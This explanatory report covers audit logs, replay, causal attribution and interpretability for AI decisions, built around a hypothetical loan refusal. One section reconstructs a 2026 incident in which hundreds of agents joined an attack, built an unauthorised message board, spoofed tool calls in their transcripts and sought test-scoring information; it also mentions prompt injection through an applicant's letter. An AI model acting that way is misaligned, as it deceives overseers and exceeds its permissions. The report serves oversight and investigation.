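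The bank can reduce this risk by comparing the log with something the recorder doesn't control. If the post room sent 212 refusal letters and the log contains 209 refusals, three are missing. The bank can also make an action depend on its record, for instance by setting the printer to print only letters with a valid log entry.

For stronger protection in the future, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the software that passes on tool calls inside a protected area of the processor. The processor can then prove to outsiders which program is running there. An operator could no longer secretly replace that program with a version that skips the log, though an attacker who obtained the processor's key could still fake the proof.

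An entry can also be intact but false. In D1, the hashes protect a yearly income of €2,400 as well as they would protect the correct €28,800. The record correctly shows what the system received, but Solozobov notes that such a record can't show whether the source was right. If the applicant never complains, her refusal will look like a correct one in the archive. To find such errors, the bank has to compare a sample of records with their sources, for example by asking payroll companies to confirm 50 incomes a month.

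False entries can be deliberate too. An attacker who takes over the recording computer can add invented entries with valid hashes, and can sign them if the signing key is on the same computer. The roots the auditor already holds protect the older entries but not anything written after the break-in.

### Three designs for agents

An agent may take hundreds of steps to produce a result, so the bank has to decide whether to make one record per step, per decision or per finished case. Three designs from 2026 differ on this. Bindschaedler and colleagues record every action. In Beshane's design, described in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a rule-based checker screens requests to an AI system, and each of its decisions gets a signed receipt. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed statement for each finished piece of work.

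| | Signed process evidence | Agent Flight Recorder | Durable decision receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Kainan and Hershman, October | Bindschaedler and colleagues, September | Beshane, August |
| Protection | Signature, and hashes of the session logs | Hash chain, Merkle tree, published roots | Signed receipts, signed Merkle roots |
| Median time | Not reported | 47.6 microseconds per event | 141.9 microseconds, or 16.0 milliseconds when the record must reach the disk first |
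| Storage | Not reported | 512 bytes per event | Not reported |
| Tested on | Nothing reported in operation | Simulated work and 38 real events | A prototype on one computer |

The times are not a ranking, because the prototypes do different work on different machines.

Kainan and Hershman, who work for a software vendor, address the problem that nobody is left to question once an agent's session ends. Their software would collect the logs of all the sessions behind one outcome, hash each log, and sign a statement listing the hashes and the tools and people involved. They developed the format mainly for program code but also apply it to customer cases, which are similar to a loan application.

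The format has few mandatory fields. A statement must name an accountable owner and the program in which the agent ran, but the model and the human reviewers are optional. In a customer case, the statement can also omit the session logs if they contain another company's secrets. A valid statement about D1 might therefore omit most of what the applicant wants to know. The bank would have to make these fields mandatory itself.

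The most useful part of the proposal for the bank is the *gate*, a check that blocks the next step if the statement is missing, has an invalid signature or breaks a declared rule. In software development, the gate would stop a program from going into use. At the bank, the gate could be a printer set up to print only letters that have a record.

The Agent Flight Recorder is the only one of the three with figures for both time and storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event as overhead, but their measurements show that these are totals. A plain log took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the recorder added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. About one event in a hundred took far longer, roughly 30 milliseconds, because the software had to close a batch and sign its root. Either delay is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a language model.

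Beshane deals with a more basic problem, which is that a record a program has saved may not be on the disk yet. The operating system usually holds it in memory for a while first. If the bank's system sends the refusal and the power fails before the record is written, the record is lost. Each signed receipt from Beshane's software therefore shows whether the record had reached the disk. An applicant who kept her receipt could also demand the matching entry, which would expose the bank if it had deleted that entry.

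Waiting for the disk on every request slowed the prototype from about 27,200 requests a second to about 242. Much of the 16 milliseconds is queueing, because the software writes records one at a time and the test had four workers. With one worker, the median was about 4 milliseconds. The bank could still record all of the day's 600 applications in under three seconds, so it has no reason to take the risk of not waiting. A company that screens thousands of card payments a second would have to choose between speed and waiting for the disk, or find a way to write many records at once.

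If a write to the log fails, Beshane's software stops accepting requests so that the log never has a gap. A full disk at the bank would then stop all lending until someone fixed it, which is another reason to have a fallback state in which officers decide by hand. The results come from a single author testing his own prototype. He rebuilt it after an earlier published version reported speeds that the software did not reproduce.

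### When several agents share a decision

Suppose the bank replaces its single language model with four agents. A coordinating agent receives the application and has one agent read the documents, another obtain the credit report and a third check the lending rules. It combines their answers and recommends a refusal. Each agent may keep its own log, with its own format, clock and case numbers. An investigator would then have to work out that "task 7731" in one log and "request b42" in another both belong to D1.

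Another gap, according to Solozobov, is that agents' logs typically record what the agents did, such as calling the credit agency, but not why they were allowed to do it. The permission may exist only in a prompt from the coordinating agent, and the software discards that prompt when the task ends. If the document agent had been told to ignore missing pages, nobody could later find out who gave that instruction.

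He rates four kinds of system by how many of six groups of evidence they produce without additional logging. The groups include the context of a decision, its logic and any human override. Systems with fixed rules produce five, systems that combine rules with machine learning produce three, ordinary machine-learning models with human review produce one, and multi-agent systems produce none. The ratings are his own analysis, and he has not tested them on real systems. He considers some of the gaps in multi-agent systems permanent. Additional logging could partly fill four of the six groups, but it would recover little of a decision's logic or of the boundary at which the decision would change.

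The usual remedy for scattered logs is a shared identifier. The coordinating agent gives D1 a number and passes that number on with every task, and each agent writes it in its own log together with the number of the task that triggered its work. The Agent Flight Recorder also stores the identity of the requesting agent, the hash of the matching entry in that agent's log, and the limits of the authority that agent passed on. An investigator can follow these hashes from the refusal back to the first instruction, even if the logs belong to different companies.

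This works only if every company involved cooperates. If the credit agency's agent is a closed commercial service, the bank can log only what it sent and what came back. An agent can also give a reason that had no influence on what it did. Solozobov therefore wants these reasons backed by checks in ordinary software, such as a rule that rejects any request for more than 24 months of credit history and logs the rejection.

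### Storage, privacy and theft

The log entries take up little space. If each of the 600 daily applications produced ten events of 512 bytes each, the bank would store about 3 megabytes a day. Payroll files and credit reports, at 2 megabytes per application, would add 1.2 gigabytes a day, nearly 400 times as much.

Solozobov's record format therefore allows full, partial and minimal records. The bank might keep full records for refusals and minimal ones for clear approvals, but it would then have less information to investigate with if an approved loan turned out to be fraudulent.

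Privacy is a harder problem than storage space. The GDPR requires the bank to hold only the personal data it needs (*data minimisation*), and for no longer than it needs them. This conflicts with a record that preserves every input the system received. The bank can resolve part of the conflict by setting different retention periods for different fields. It might keep the score, threshold and version numbers for several years and delete the payroll file much earlier.

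Beshane's records contain hashes and selected metadata instead of the original request. If the applicant still has her payroll file, the bank can hash it and confirm that the system received the same one. If she has lost it, the hash is no help, and the wrong income may never be discovered.

The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the contents and stores them apart from the log, which holds only their hashes. The bank can then delete the payroll file without breaking the Merkle tree, whereas deleting a loan from the training table made the table's hash useless.

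The software can also erase contents by destroying the key that decrypts them, but it calculates each event's key from a key for the whole batch. Destroying only the key for D1 would not erase D1's contents, because anyone with the batch key could recalculate it. The bank would have to destroy the batch key. To keep the other 99 events, it would first have to re-encrypt them. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies the GDPR.

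A complete log is also an attractive target for thieves. It contains incomes, credit reports and home addresses, along with the prompts and thresholds a fraudster would need to prepare a successful application. The log could hold several years of files, while the lending system itself might hold only the current ones.

The agents should therefore be able to add entries but not read or change old ones. Kainan and Hershman recommend that no tool the agent can call should have access to the log store or the signing key. Otherwise, a hidden instruction in an applicant's letter could lead the agent to send out other people's records or rewrite its own entries.

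Investigators seldom need access to every record. With the Agent Flight Recorder, an auditor examining three events out of a thousand can receive three keys that open only those three records. However, all the keys derive from one master secret, so a thief who obtained that secret and the encrypted files could read every record. The bank should keep the master secret on separate hardware, controlled by people who do not run the lending system.

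## Replaying a decision and finding its cause

With a complete and tamper-evident record of D1, the bank can show what happened to the application on 12 May. To find out whether a correct income would have changed the result, and which step was at fault, it also needs *replay*, which means running a recorded decision again under the same conditions to obtain the same result. If the replay ends in the same refusal, an investigator can change one thing, such as the income, and attribute any new result to that change. She can't do this if the result varies even when she changes nothing.

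The scoring model M1 is fairly easy to replay because it is a fixed calculation on a few figures. Solozobov notes that decisions become harder to recover if a model keeps learning in use, if preparing its inputs involves random steps, or if the company can't retrieve the data as it stood at the time. The language model that read the applicant's documents is harder to replay even when none of these conditions applies.

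### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can remove this randomness by setting the *temperature* to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt usually does not produce the same text every time.

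Horace He and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) that they got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

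The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost to rounding too. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

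Horace He and his colleagues showed that the calculations behind a model's answer almost never depend on which core of a graphics chip (GPU) finishes first. When they repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results matched to the last digit. The order of addition therefore varies for a different reason from the one many engineers assumed, which was that the chip's many cores work at once and whichever finishes first adds its result first.

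The order of additions depends on how many other requests the server is handling. A server processes requests in batches. When a batch is large, each core can add up all the numbers for its own part of the work. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and combines the partial results. The numbers for the same request can therefore be added in a different order when the server is busy than when it is quiet. This also happens on other kinds of chip.

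The resulting differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. A different token may also change the rest of the output, because each later token depends on the ones before it. Suppose that on 12 May the most probable continuation was to copy €2,400 as the yearly income, and marking the figure as implausible was a close second. If the bank replays D1 on a quieter day in July, their order could flip and the file would go to an officer. The bank might wrongly conclude that somebody had falsified the record, or that the fault had gone away.

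### What repeatable arithmetic costs

*Batch-invariant* computation fixes this by adding up the numbers for each request in the same order, however many other requests the software is processing. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in a language model that add up long lists of numbers. For matrix multiplication, it used the same procedure for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than the standard software.

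Attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, was harder. Standard software divides a long text into as many parts as it needs to keep the cores busy, so it might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 one time and eight smaller parts the next. The new version fixes the size of the parts, so with a size of 256, the same text always becomes three parts of 256 tokens and one of 232.

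With the new software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. To measure the slowdown, the team had a small model on one GPU write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a better attention routine reduced this to 42, still 62% longer than the standard software. The team had put little work into speed. Twelve days later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a version for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. This version builds on the same routines, and LMSYS describes it as high-throughput.

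This is a direct trade of performance for traceability, although it costs speed and not, as far as anyone has shown, the quality of the answers. The bank can easily afford it. If each of its 600 daily applications needed ten answers like those in the test, the extra computing time would be about a minute and a half a day. A company that serves millions of users and already runs its chips at full capacity would need roughly 60% more of them at the measured rate. Developers may still adopt the method for their own reasons. Thinking Machines Lab found that small numerical differences between the software that generates a model's training answers and the software that learns from them could make training collapse, and that exact agreement prevented this. (A standard statistical correction also prevented it.)

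To make a decision repeatable, the bank has to accept the overhead of batch-invariant computation when it makes the decision. If it switches this on only for the investigation, the replays will agree with each other, but perhaps not with what happened on 12 May. The guarantee also covers only one combination of hardware and software, because a different chip or a new version of the framework can change the arithmetic. If the bank rents its language model as an online service, it depends on the supplier to keep that combination available.

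When batch invariance is unavailable, Mahale proposes measuring how unreliable the replay is. The investigator first repeats the decision many times without changing anything and counts how often the result differs. Differences smaller than this background variation do not count as effects.

A replay must also be isolated from the outside world. A credit report requested in July may differ from the one used in May because the applicant has since repaid a debt, so the replay should use the agency's recorded reply. It should also not print a second refusal letter. Mahale wants every tool labelled as safe or unsafe to run again, and wants the replay to block any unsafe tool and record that it did so.

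### Two ways to measure a step's effect

Even a perfect replay of D1 shows only every step in order, from reading the payroll file to calling M1, and does not identify which of them caused the outcome. *Causal attribution* means estimating how much one step contributed to the outcome. The usual approach is to redo that step, let the rest of the process run, and measure how much the outcome changes on average.

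Mahale shows with an artificial chain of four steps how this can go wrong. Each step produces a 0 or a 1:

1. An inert step flips a coin. Nothing depends on it.
2. A retrieval step, which stands for fetching a document, also flips a coin.
3. Another inert step flips a coin, and again nothing depends on it.
4. An action step copies the retrieval's result with a probability of 90% and otherwise does the opposite.

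The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the action. In the run Mahale examines, both were 1, so the outcome was 1. He redoes one step at a time and compares the average of the new outcomes with the original.

| Step redone | Later steps get fresh randomness | Later steps keep their original randomness |
|---|---|---|
| First inert step | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Second inert step | −0.05 | 0 |
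| Action | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, the first inert step gets exactly the same importance score as the retrieval. The retrieval comes after it, so replaying from the inert step also repeats the retrieval's coin flip. The new flip gives 0 half the time, which lowers the average outcome from 1 to 0.5 even though the inert step does not cause this drop. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so more repetitions would not separate them.

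The investigator can instead give every later step the random number it had in the original run. When she redoes the first inert step, the retrieval gives 1 again, the action copies it, and the outcome doesn't change. When she redoes the retrieval, it gives 0 half the time. The action then copies the 0 and the outcome drops to 0, so the average change is −0.50. Now only the steps that affect the outcome have nonzero scores.

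### When the decisive step scores zero

This better method fails on about one run in ten, when the action did the opposite of the retrieval. Suppose the retrieval gave 1 and the action gave 0, so the outcome was 0.5. The investigator redoes the retrieval and gets 0. The action keeps its original randomness, so it does the opposite again and gives 1. The outcome is still 0.5, so the retrieval scores exactly 0, like the inert steps.

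The retrieval did have an effect in these runs. If the investigator holds the action at 0 and redoes only the retrieval, the average outcome changes by −0.25, which is the retrieval's direct effect. Its indirect effect, through the action, is +0.25, so the two cancel. Something similar could happen at the bank if a large bonus in a payroll file raised an applicant's score but also triggered a fraud check that lowered it.

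The cancellation is exact only because the retrieval and the action count equally towards the outcome. If the retrieval counted for 60% and the action for 40%, the same arithmetic would give a score of −0.10 on such a run, still much smaller in magnitude than the −0.50 that the retrieval would score on an ordinary run. A score near zero from a single run is therefore weak evidence that a step did not matter, and an applicant who contests her refusal has only one run to examine.

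A step also scores zero if redoing it always gives the same result. At temperature zero this applies to every language model step, so if the bank has made its system fully repeatable, none of these steps would appear to be a cause. Mahale recommends reporting how often the redone step changed, because if it never changed, a score of zero doesn't measure the step's effect. The investigator can instead impose a different result. For D1, she could replace the yearly income of €2,400 with €28,800 and let the later steps run. If the system then approves the loan, the wrong income was necessary for the refusal.

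Measuring a direct effect also has a weakness. The investigator changes an earlier step but keeps the later steps as they were, and the real system might rarely behave that way. For example, the action might go against a changed retrieval in only one ordinary run in ten, so a large part of the estimate would rest on a combination that seldom occurs.

Reporting direct and indirect effects as percentages is also risky, because the two can have opposite signs. In a variant of the chain, the direct effect for Mahale is −0.10, the indirect effect is +0.40 and the total is +0.30. The indirect effect is then 133% of the total, which makes no sense as a share. The bank should report both effects with their signs.

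People can disagree about the cause even when they agree on the measurements. Jaineet Shah proposed in June 2026 to blame the last step that still had a measurable effect, roughly the point at which the outcome became settled. Mahale applied that rule to 60 runs of his chain, and it identified the action as the cause every time. His own measure, which selects the step with the largest effect when the original randomness is held fixed, identified the retrieval in 52 runs. For D1, Shah's rule might point to the call to M1, and Mahale's measure to the reading of the payroll file. The officer needs Shah's rule to find where she could last have stopped the refusal, and Mahale's measure to find what to repair.

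### What the record must contain

Mahale lists what a company has to store to do these calculations. Much of it would not be in an ordinary decision record.

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every step's input and output, and which step used which result | The investigator has nothing to hold fixed or replace |
| The key that generated each random choice | Later steps get fresh randomness, and an inert step can look decisive |
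| The probabilities from which the model's software chose | Replays drift apart more than they need to |
| Model version, software, chip, and whether the arithmetic was batch-invariant | A real effect looks the same as a rounding difference |
| What each tool read from outside, and when | The replay compares two different situations |
| The rule that produced the final decision, with no language model in it | Variation in the rule gets mixed up with the effect of the step |

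The random key takes no extra work if developers plan for it, but they cannot add it afterwards. It must depend only on the case, the step and the repetition number. If the software takes the next random number from a running sequence, one extra step in the replay changes the number that every later step gets.

The probabilities take the most storage, and the reason for keeping them is less obvious. Software usually picks a token by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as one token's probability, and choosing the token whose segment contains a random number. Suppose "approve" covers the line up to 0.50 and "refer" covers the part from 0.50 to 0.80. A random number of 0.52 gives "refer", but if the investigator's change raises the probability of "approve" to 0.55, the same number gives "approve". Every later boundary moves too, so a small change near the start of the line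 can affect whether many other tokens are chosen.

Mahale simulated this for pairs of distributions that differed in 18% of their total probability. Reusing the random number gave the same token 63% of the time in one case with 32 possible tokens, but 0.4% of the time in another with 100,000. A method that compares the old and new probabilities gave the same token 82% of the time in every case, the highest rate any method can achieve. But this method needs the old probabilities, which are lost unless the bank stores them or can recalculate them exactly.

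All of this comes from a draft by a single author, Mahale, who tested his methods on chains he had built himself. The tests show that the calculations are correct when the true causes are known, but not how the methods perform on real agents with hundreds of steps. Redoing one step at a time also misses cases in which two steps matter only in combination. Mahale planned an experiment on whether the features that monitoring tools display, such as how long a step took or how much text it produced, point to the steps that mattered. He didn't have the live system making regulated decisions that the experiment required, so he published the plan without running it. No company has tried to keep the records he specifies.

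### When a log can answer a legal question

Regulators and courts often ask simpler questions than which step caused an outcome, such as whether a person could have intervened or whether confidential data left the company. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can satisfy a duty to record events and still not be enough to answer such questions, however well the company protects it against tampering.

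A log alone cannot answer a yes-or-no question if two different histories would have produced the same log but the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. According to Janssen, a record that settles this kind of question must assign events to the categories that the law uses, such as "protected data", and must contain the relation between events that the answer depends on, such as that one message was derived from another.

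The log shows that officer 17 confirmed the refusal at 14:05:21, but not whether she could still have stopped it. Her override may have been active until the letters went out that evening, or the letter may have gone to the printer at 14:04, in which case her confirmation changed nothing. A log of actions and times that leaves out the printer would be identical in both cases, so the bank also has to record who had the authority to intervene, and until when.

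Janssen's main example involves two agents in one company. The first is allowed to read confidential files about a planned deal, and the second is allowed to send messages to the traders. The log shows that the first agent read the files and the second sent a message. The legal question is whether information from the files reached the traders. An investigator can't tell from the log, however many such actions it records, unless it also records what the message was based on.

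Mahale applies the argument to the AI Act. A plain log may meet part of the recording duty in Article 12, and he doesn't claim that the Act prescribes a particular format. His concern is Article 14, on human oversight, because a company whose records can't show that a person was able to intervene has poor evidence that its oversight was effective. He finds a similar gap in Article 73(6), which requires providers to investigate serious incidents but doesn't specify the records they need. Until providers have informed the authorities, it also forbids them to alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which is a good reason to replay decisions on a copy.

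Janssen's criterion is close to true by definition, as he partly concedes by listing triviality among the possible objections. It also covers only what a record can prove by itself, whereas a court could learn when the letter became final from the printer settings or a witness. A record that meets both conditions may still be false, since somebody could have labelled protected data as harmless. The criterion is most useful as a test the bank can run in advance, by writing down the ten questions a regulator is most likely to ask and checking whether the log contains an answer to each. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts try to answer such questions from records with different amounts of detail, but he has not reported results.

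He also leaves out questions about patterns over many cases, such as whether a system discriminates. No single decision record could settle those.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested how much investigators can learn from the records of a real failure. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published an independent review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission.

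The most useful step was to link each message to the agents that wrote and read it, the kind of relation Janssen's criterion requires. The investigators could use these links to establish how the agents found one another, who coordinated the work, and how about 700 agents came to join the attack. The written reasoning suggested a motive. Many agents had been given test tasks that were mistakenly made impossible, and they seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

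The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times. To check whether they had the right transcripts, they took 100 random messages and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. But most transcripts had small gaps, and some communication took place elsewhere.

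At least 96 transcripts contained spoofed tool calls, in which the transcript shows one command but the agent ran another. This spoofing was small in scale and easy to recognise, apparently because the agents were only testing the technique. The investigators could not rule out more careful spoofing, which would be harder to detect.

Other gaps arose because the records were incomplete. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. The investigators suspect that some outside process shut them down, but they could not identify it from the evidence they had.

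They also could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. In Mahale's terms, they could reconstruct the sequence of events but not replay it, so they could not test whether an agent given a solvable task would still have joined the attack. Their view that the impossible tasks contributed is plausible and fits the agents' reasoning, but it is an interpretation of texts.

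Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used AI agents to read most of them, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the analysis "very credulous", as The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports. The investigators checked samples by hand but could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

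OpenAI set the scope of the review and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR state that any other removal important to their conclusions is disclosed in the report. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data, after which they substantially revised their account. They had first thought that one label referred to a phase of a project, but it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

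The investigation did not cover how training led the agents to behave this way. METR want independent researchers to investigate such causes too, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The researchers would examine whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove its cause. METR expect a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggest publishing the basic facts from a narrower one first.

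## Whether a more understandable system performs worse

Investigations like METR's would be easier if people could follow a model's computation directly. Developers often object that such a model would perform worse, but this could mean three things. At the bank, an understandable system might make more wrong predictions about the same applicants. It might predict equally well but need more computing power. Or its predictions might be just as good, but the officers who use it might make worse decisions because seeing some of its workings changes how they treat its advice. Cheaper chips would help only with the need for computing power, and better training for the officers would improve only the decisions they make with the system.

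### Data in tables

The claim that accuracy requires opaque models is weakest for data in tables, such as the bank's applications. The usual opaque choice for such data is *boosted trees*, a method that adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the table's columns mean something, like income or missed payments, and somebody has prepared the data carefully. Many different models usually fit the same table almost equally well, so there is a fair chance that one is simple. Developers who can read a model also notice mistakes in its data, and correcting those can raise accuracy.

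Rudin's "often" leaves room for exceptions. An *additive model* gives every feature its own curve and adds up the results, so a person can check one curve at a time, but it can't represent features that matter more in combination. Suppose four equally common groups of applicants have these true scores:

| Group | True score | Closest additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, short time in job | 0.20 | 0.125 |
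| High income, short time in job | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| Low income, long time in job | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| High income, long time in job | 0.90 | 0.825 |

The additive model is off by 0.075 for every group. This error can change a decision only when the true score is within 0.075 of the threshold. A developer can remove the error by adding a term for the pair of features, which a person can read as a small two-way table. But with twenty features there are 190 possible pairs, and a model that used them all would no longer be easy to check.

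How much accuracy the bank would lose depends on its own data, so it should train both kinds of model and compare them on the same past loans. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 5,000 loans, and the boosted trees are right on 105 of those and the additive model on 95. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, and chance alone could easily produce it. If the split were 130 to 70, the difference would be 1.2 points and probably real. That is about seven of the day's 600 applications, and the bank would have to decide whether seven better predictions a day are worth a model that nobody can check. (A readable scorecard can also lose accuracy because applicants adapt to it, but that results from disclosing the rule, not from the form of the model.)

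### Language models with most weights at zero

Rudin's argument doesn't carry over easily to language models, because a single word means little by itself and nobody can write a scorecard that captures how English works. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* instead study the internal mechanisms of a trained network. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

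One obstacle is that individual neurons in an ordinary network respond to many unrelated things. A common hypothesis, called *superposition*, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Researchers at OpenAI tried to prevent this by giving each neuron very few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code as follows:

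1. Carry out an ordinary training step, which adjusts the weights.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the weights that are largest in absolute value and set all the others to zero. Every matrix keeps the same share.
3. Repeat, starting with all the weights and gradually lowering the share that survives.

In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons. The ordinary models used for comparison are called *dense* because nearly all their weights are nonzero.

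To measure how understandable the models were, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the two need different commands.

For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task, called a *circuit*. It removed parts by freezing them at their average activity, so that they no longer carried information about the input, and stopped at a fixed level of error. Gao and colleagues considered a model more understandable if its circuits had fewer connections. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. Freezing only the parts in the circuit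 severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model uses it to choose the matching closing mark.

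### What the sparse models cost

This clarity can require developers to accept a less capable model or use more computing power. If they keep the total number of weights the same and set more of them to zero, the model becomes easier to understand but predicts less well. A sparse model as capable as a given dense one needs 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, both to train and to run. If the language model that reads the bank's letters cost €20,000 a year to run, an equally capable sparse model would, at that rate, cost between €2 million and €20 million a year.

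Better software could reduce the inefficiency. For example, many neurons in the current models become inactive during training. But Gao and colleagues don't expect networks with irregularly scattered zero weights ever to become as efficient as dense ones, and they consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way.

When the team increased the total number of weights but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models became both more capable and easier to understand. A larger matrix offers more choice of which connections to keep, and each neuron has fewer connections on average. The trade-off between capability and interpretability is therefore not fixed, at least among small models. The team has not yet been able to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that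 have no simple description.

The number of connections is only a stand-in for understanding. The team examined three circuits by hand, which took about one researcher-day each. They chose circuits that looked simple, but could still only partly explain the one that tracks a variable's type.

### A circuit that predicted errors

The circuit for closing lists shows what a developer can gain from reading a model. Python lists can contain other lists, so the model must decide whether to write one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that it works in three steps:

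1. A detector marks every opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages these marks over all the text so far.
3. A second head compares the average with a threshold. If the average is higher, the model writes two closing brackets.

A model that chooses how many closing brackets to write from the average number of opening brackets per token, rather than their count, can write too few or too many. Suppose it writes two when the average is above 0.15 and one when it is below. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the same nested list is 40 tokens long, the average falls to 0.05 and the model writes only one. A simple list with one opening bracket in ten tokens averages 0.1, but a stray opening bracket in a comment before it raises the average to 2 in 11, or 0.18, and the model writes one closing bracket too many.

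The numbers above are only an illustration, but the team did predict both errors from the circuit and then produce them in the model. The error on long lists also appeared in dense models of similar ability, so by studying the sparse model, the researchers had found a fault in models they couldn't read. If this happens often, a developer could keep using the efficient dense model and study a sparse one to look for the dense model's weaknesses, which would avoid most of the cost of running a sparse model. However, a single small circuit is weak evidence for such a plan.

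A more direct route is to connect the two kinds of model. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with translators between them at every layer. They then changed the part of a sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect, and the team calls these results preliminary.

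### Whether single weights have a meaning

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other texts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description of when a weight matters could hold across all the model's inputs. They removed one weight at a time, found the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most, and used another language model to generate up to 100 candidate descriptions of those places. One weight mattered mainly around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

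Each description had to pass a test covering both the text it applied to and the rest. Suppose removing a weight increases the model's error by 10 units. If restoring it only where the description applies removes 9 of those units, and restoring it everywhere else removes 1, the description scores 90%. The pass mark was 75%, and a description that applied to more than half of the text didn't count, because "always" would otherwise pass. The last column below shows the share of weights that still passed reliably on ten fresh samples of text.

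| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so they are the fairest comparison. Weights in the sparse model were about six times as likely to have a reliable description. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match these results, and the stricter figures are safer to use.

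Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights tested had no description that passed testing. Some may need a longer description, and others matter so little that their effect is hard to measure. About a quarter of the weights with a large effect had a description that passed. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases. The sparse models are therefore considerably more readable than ordinary ones, but far less readable than a scorecard.

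### Whether abler models reason more readably

The bank might settle for a language model whose written reasoning is readable, even if its weights are not. Researchers usually test such reasoning with a *monitor*, a second language model that reads it and judges what influenced the answer. For example, they add a hint to a question and ask the monitor whether the model used it. *Monitorability* is how well the monitor can make these judgments. In the hint test, a common score multiplies the share of hint-influenced answers that the monitor catches by the share of other answers that it correctly clears. If it catches 80% and clears 90%, the score is 0.72.

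In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tracked these scores while two small models learned from problems with automatically checkable answers. Earlier researchers had noticed that monitorability often rises early in such training, even though the training doesn't reward it. Xiong and colleagues found the same pattern, but the gains depended heavily on the training data and mostly came within the first 300 steps.

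The link between monitorability and capability was weak and variable. As task performance improved in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, monitorability rose in mathematics but often fell in other subjects. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the relationship was negative in mathematics and more strongly positive in programming. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model's reasoning will be easier or harder to read.

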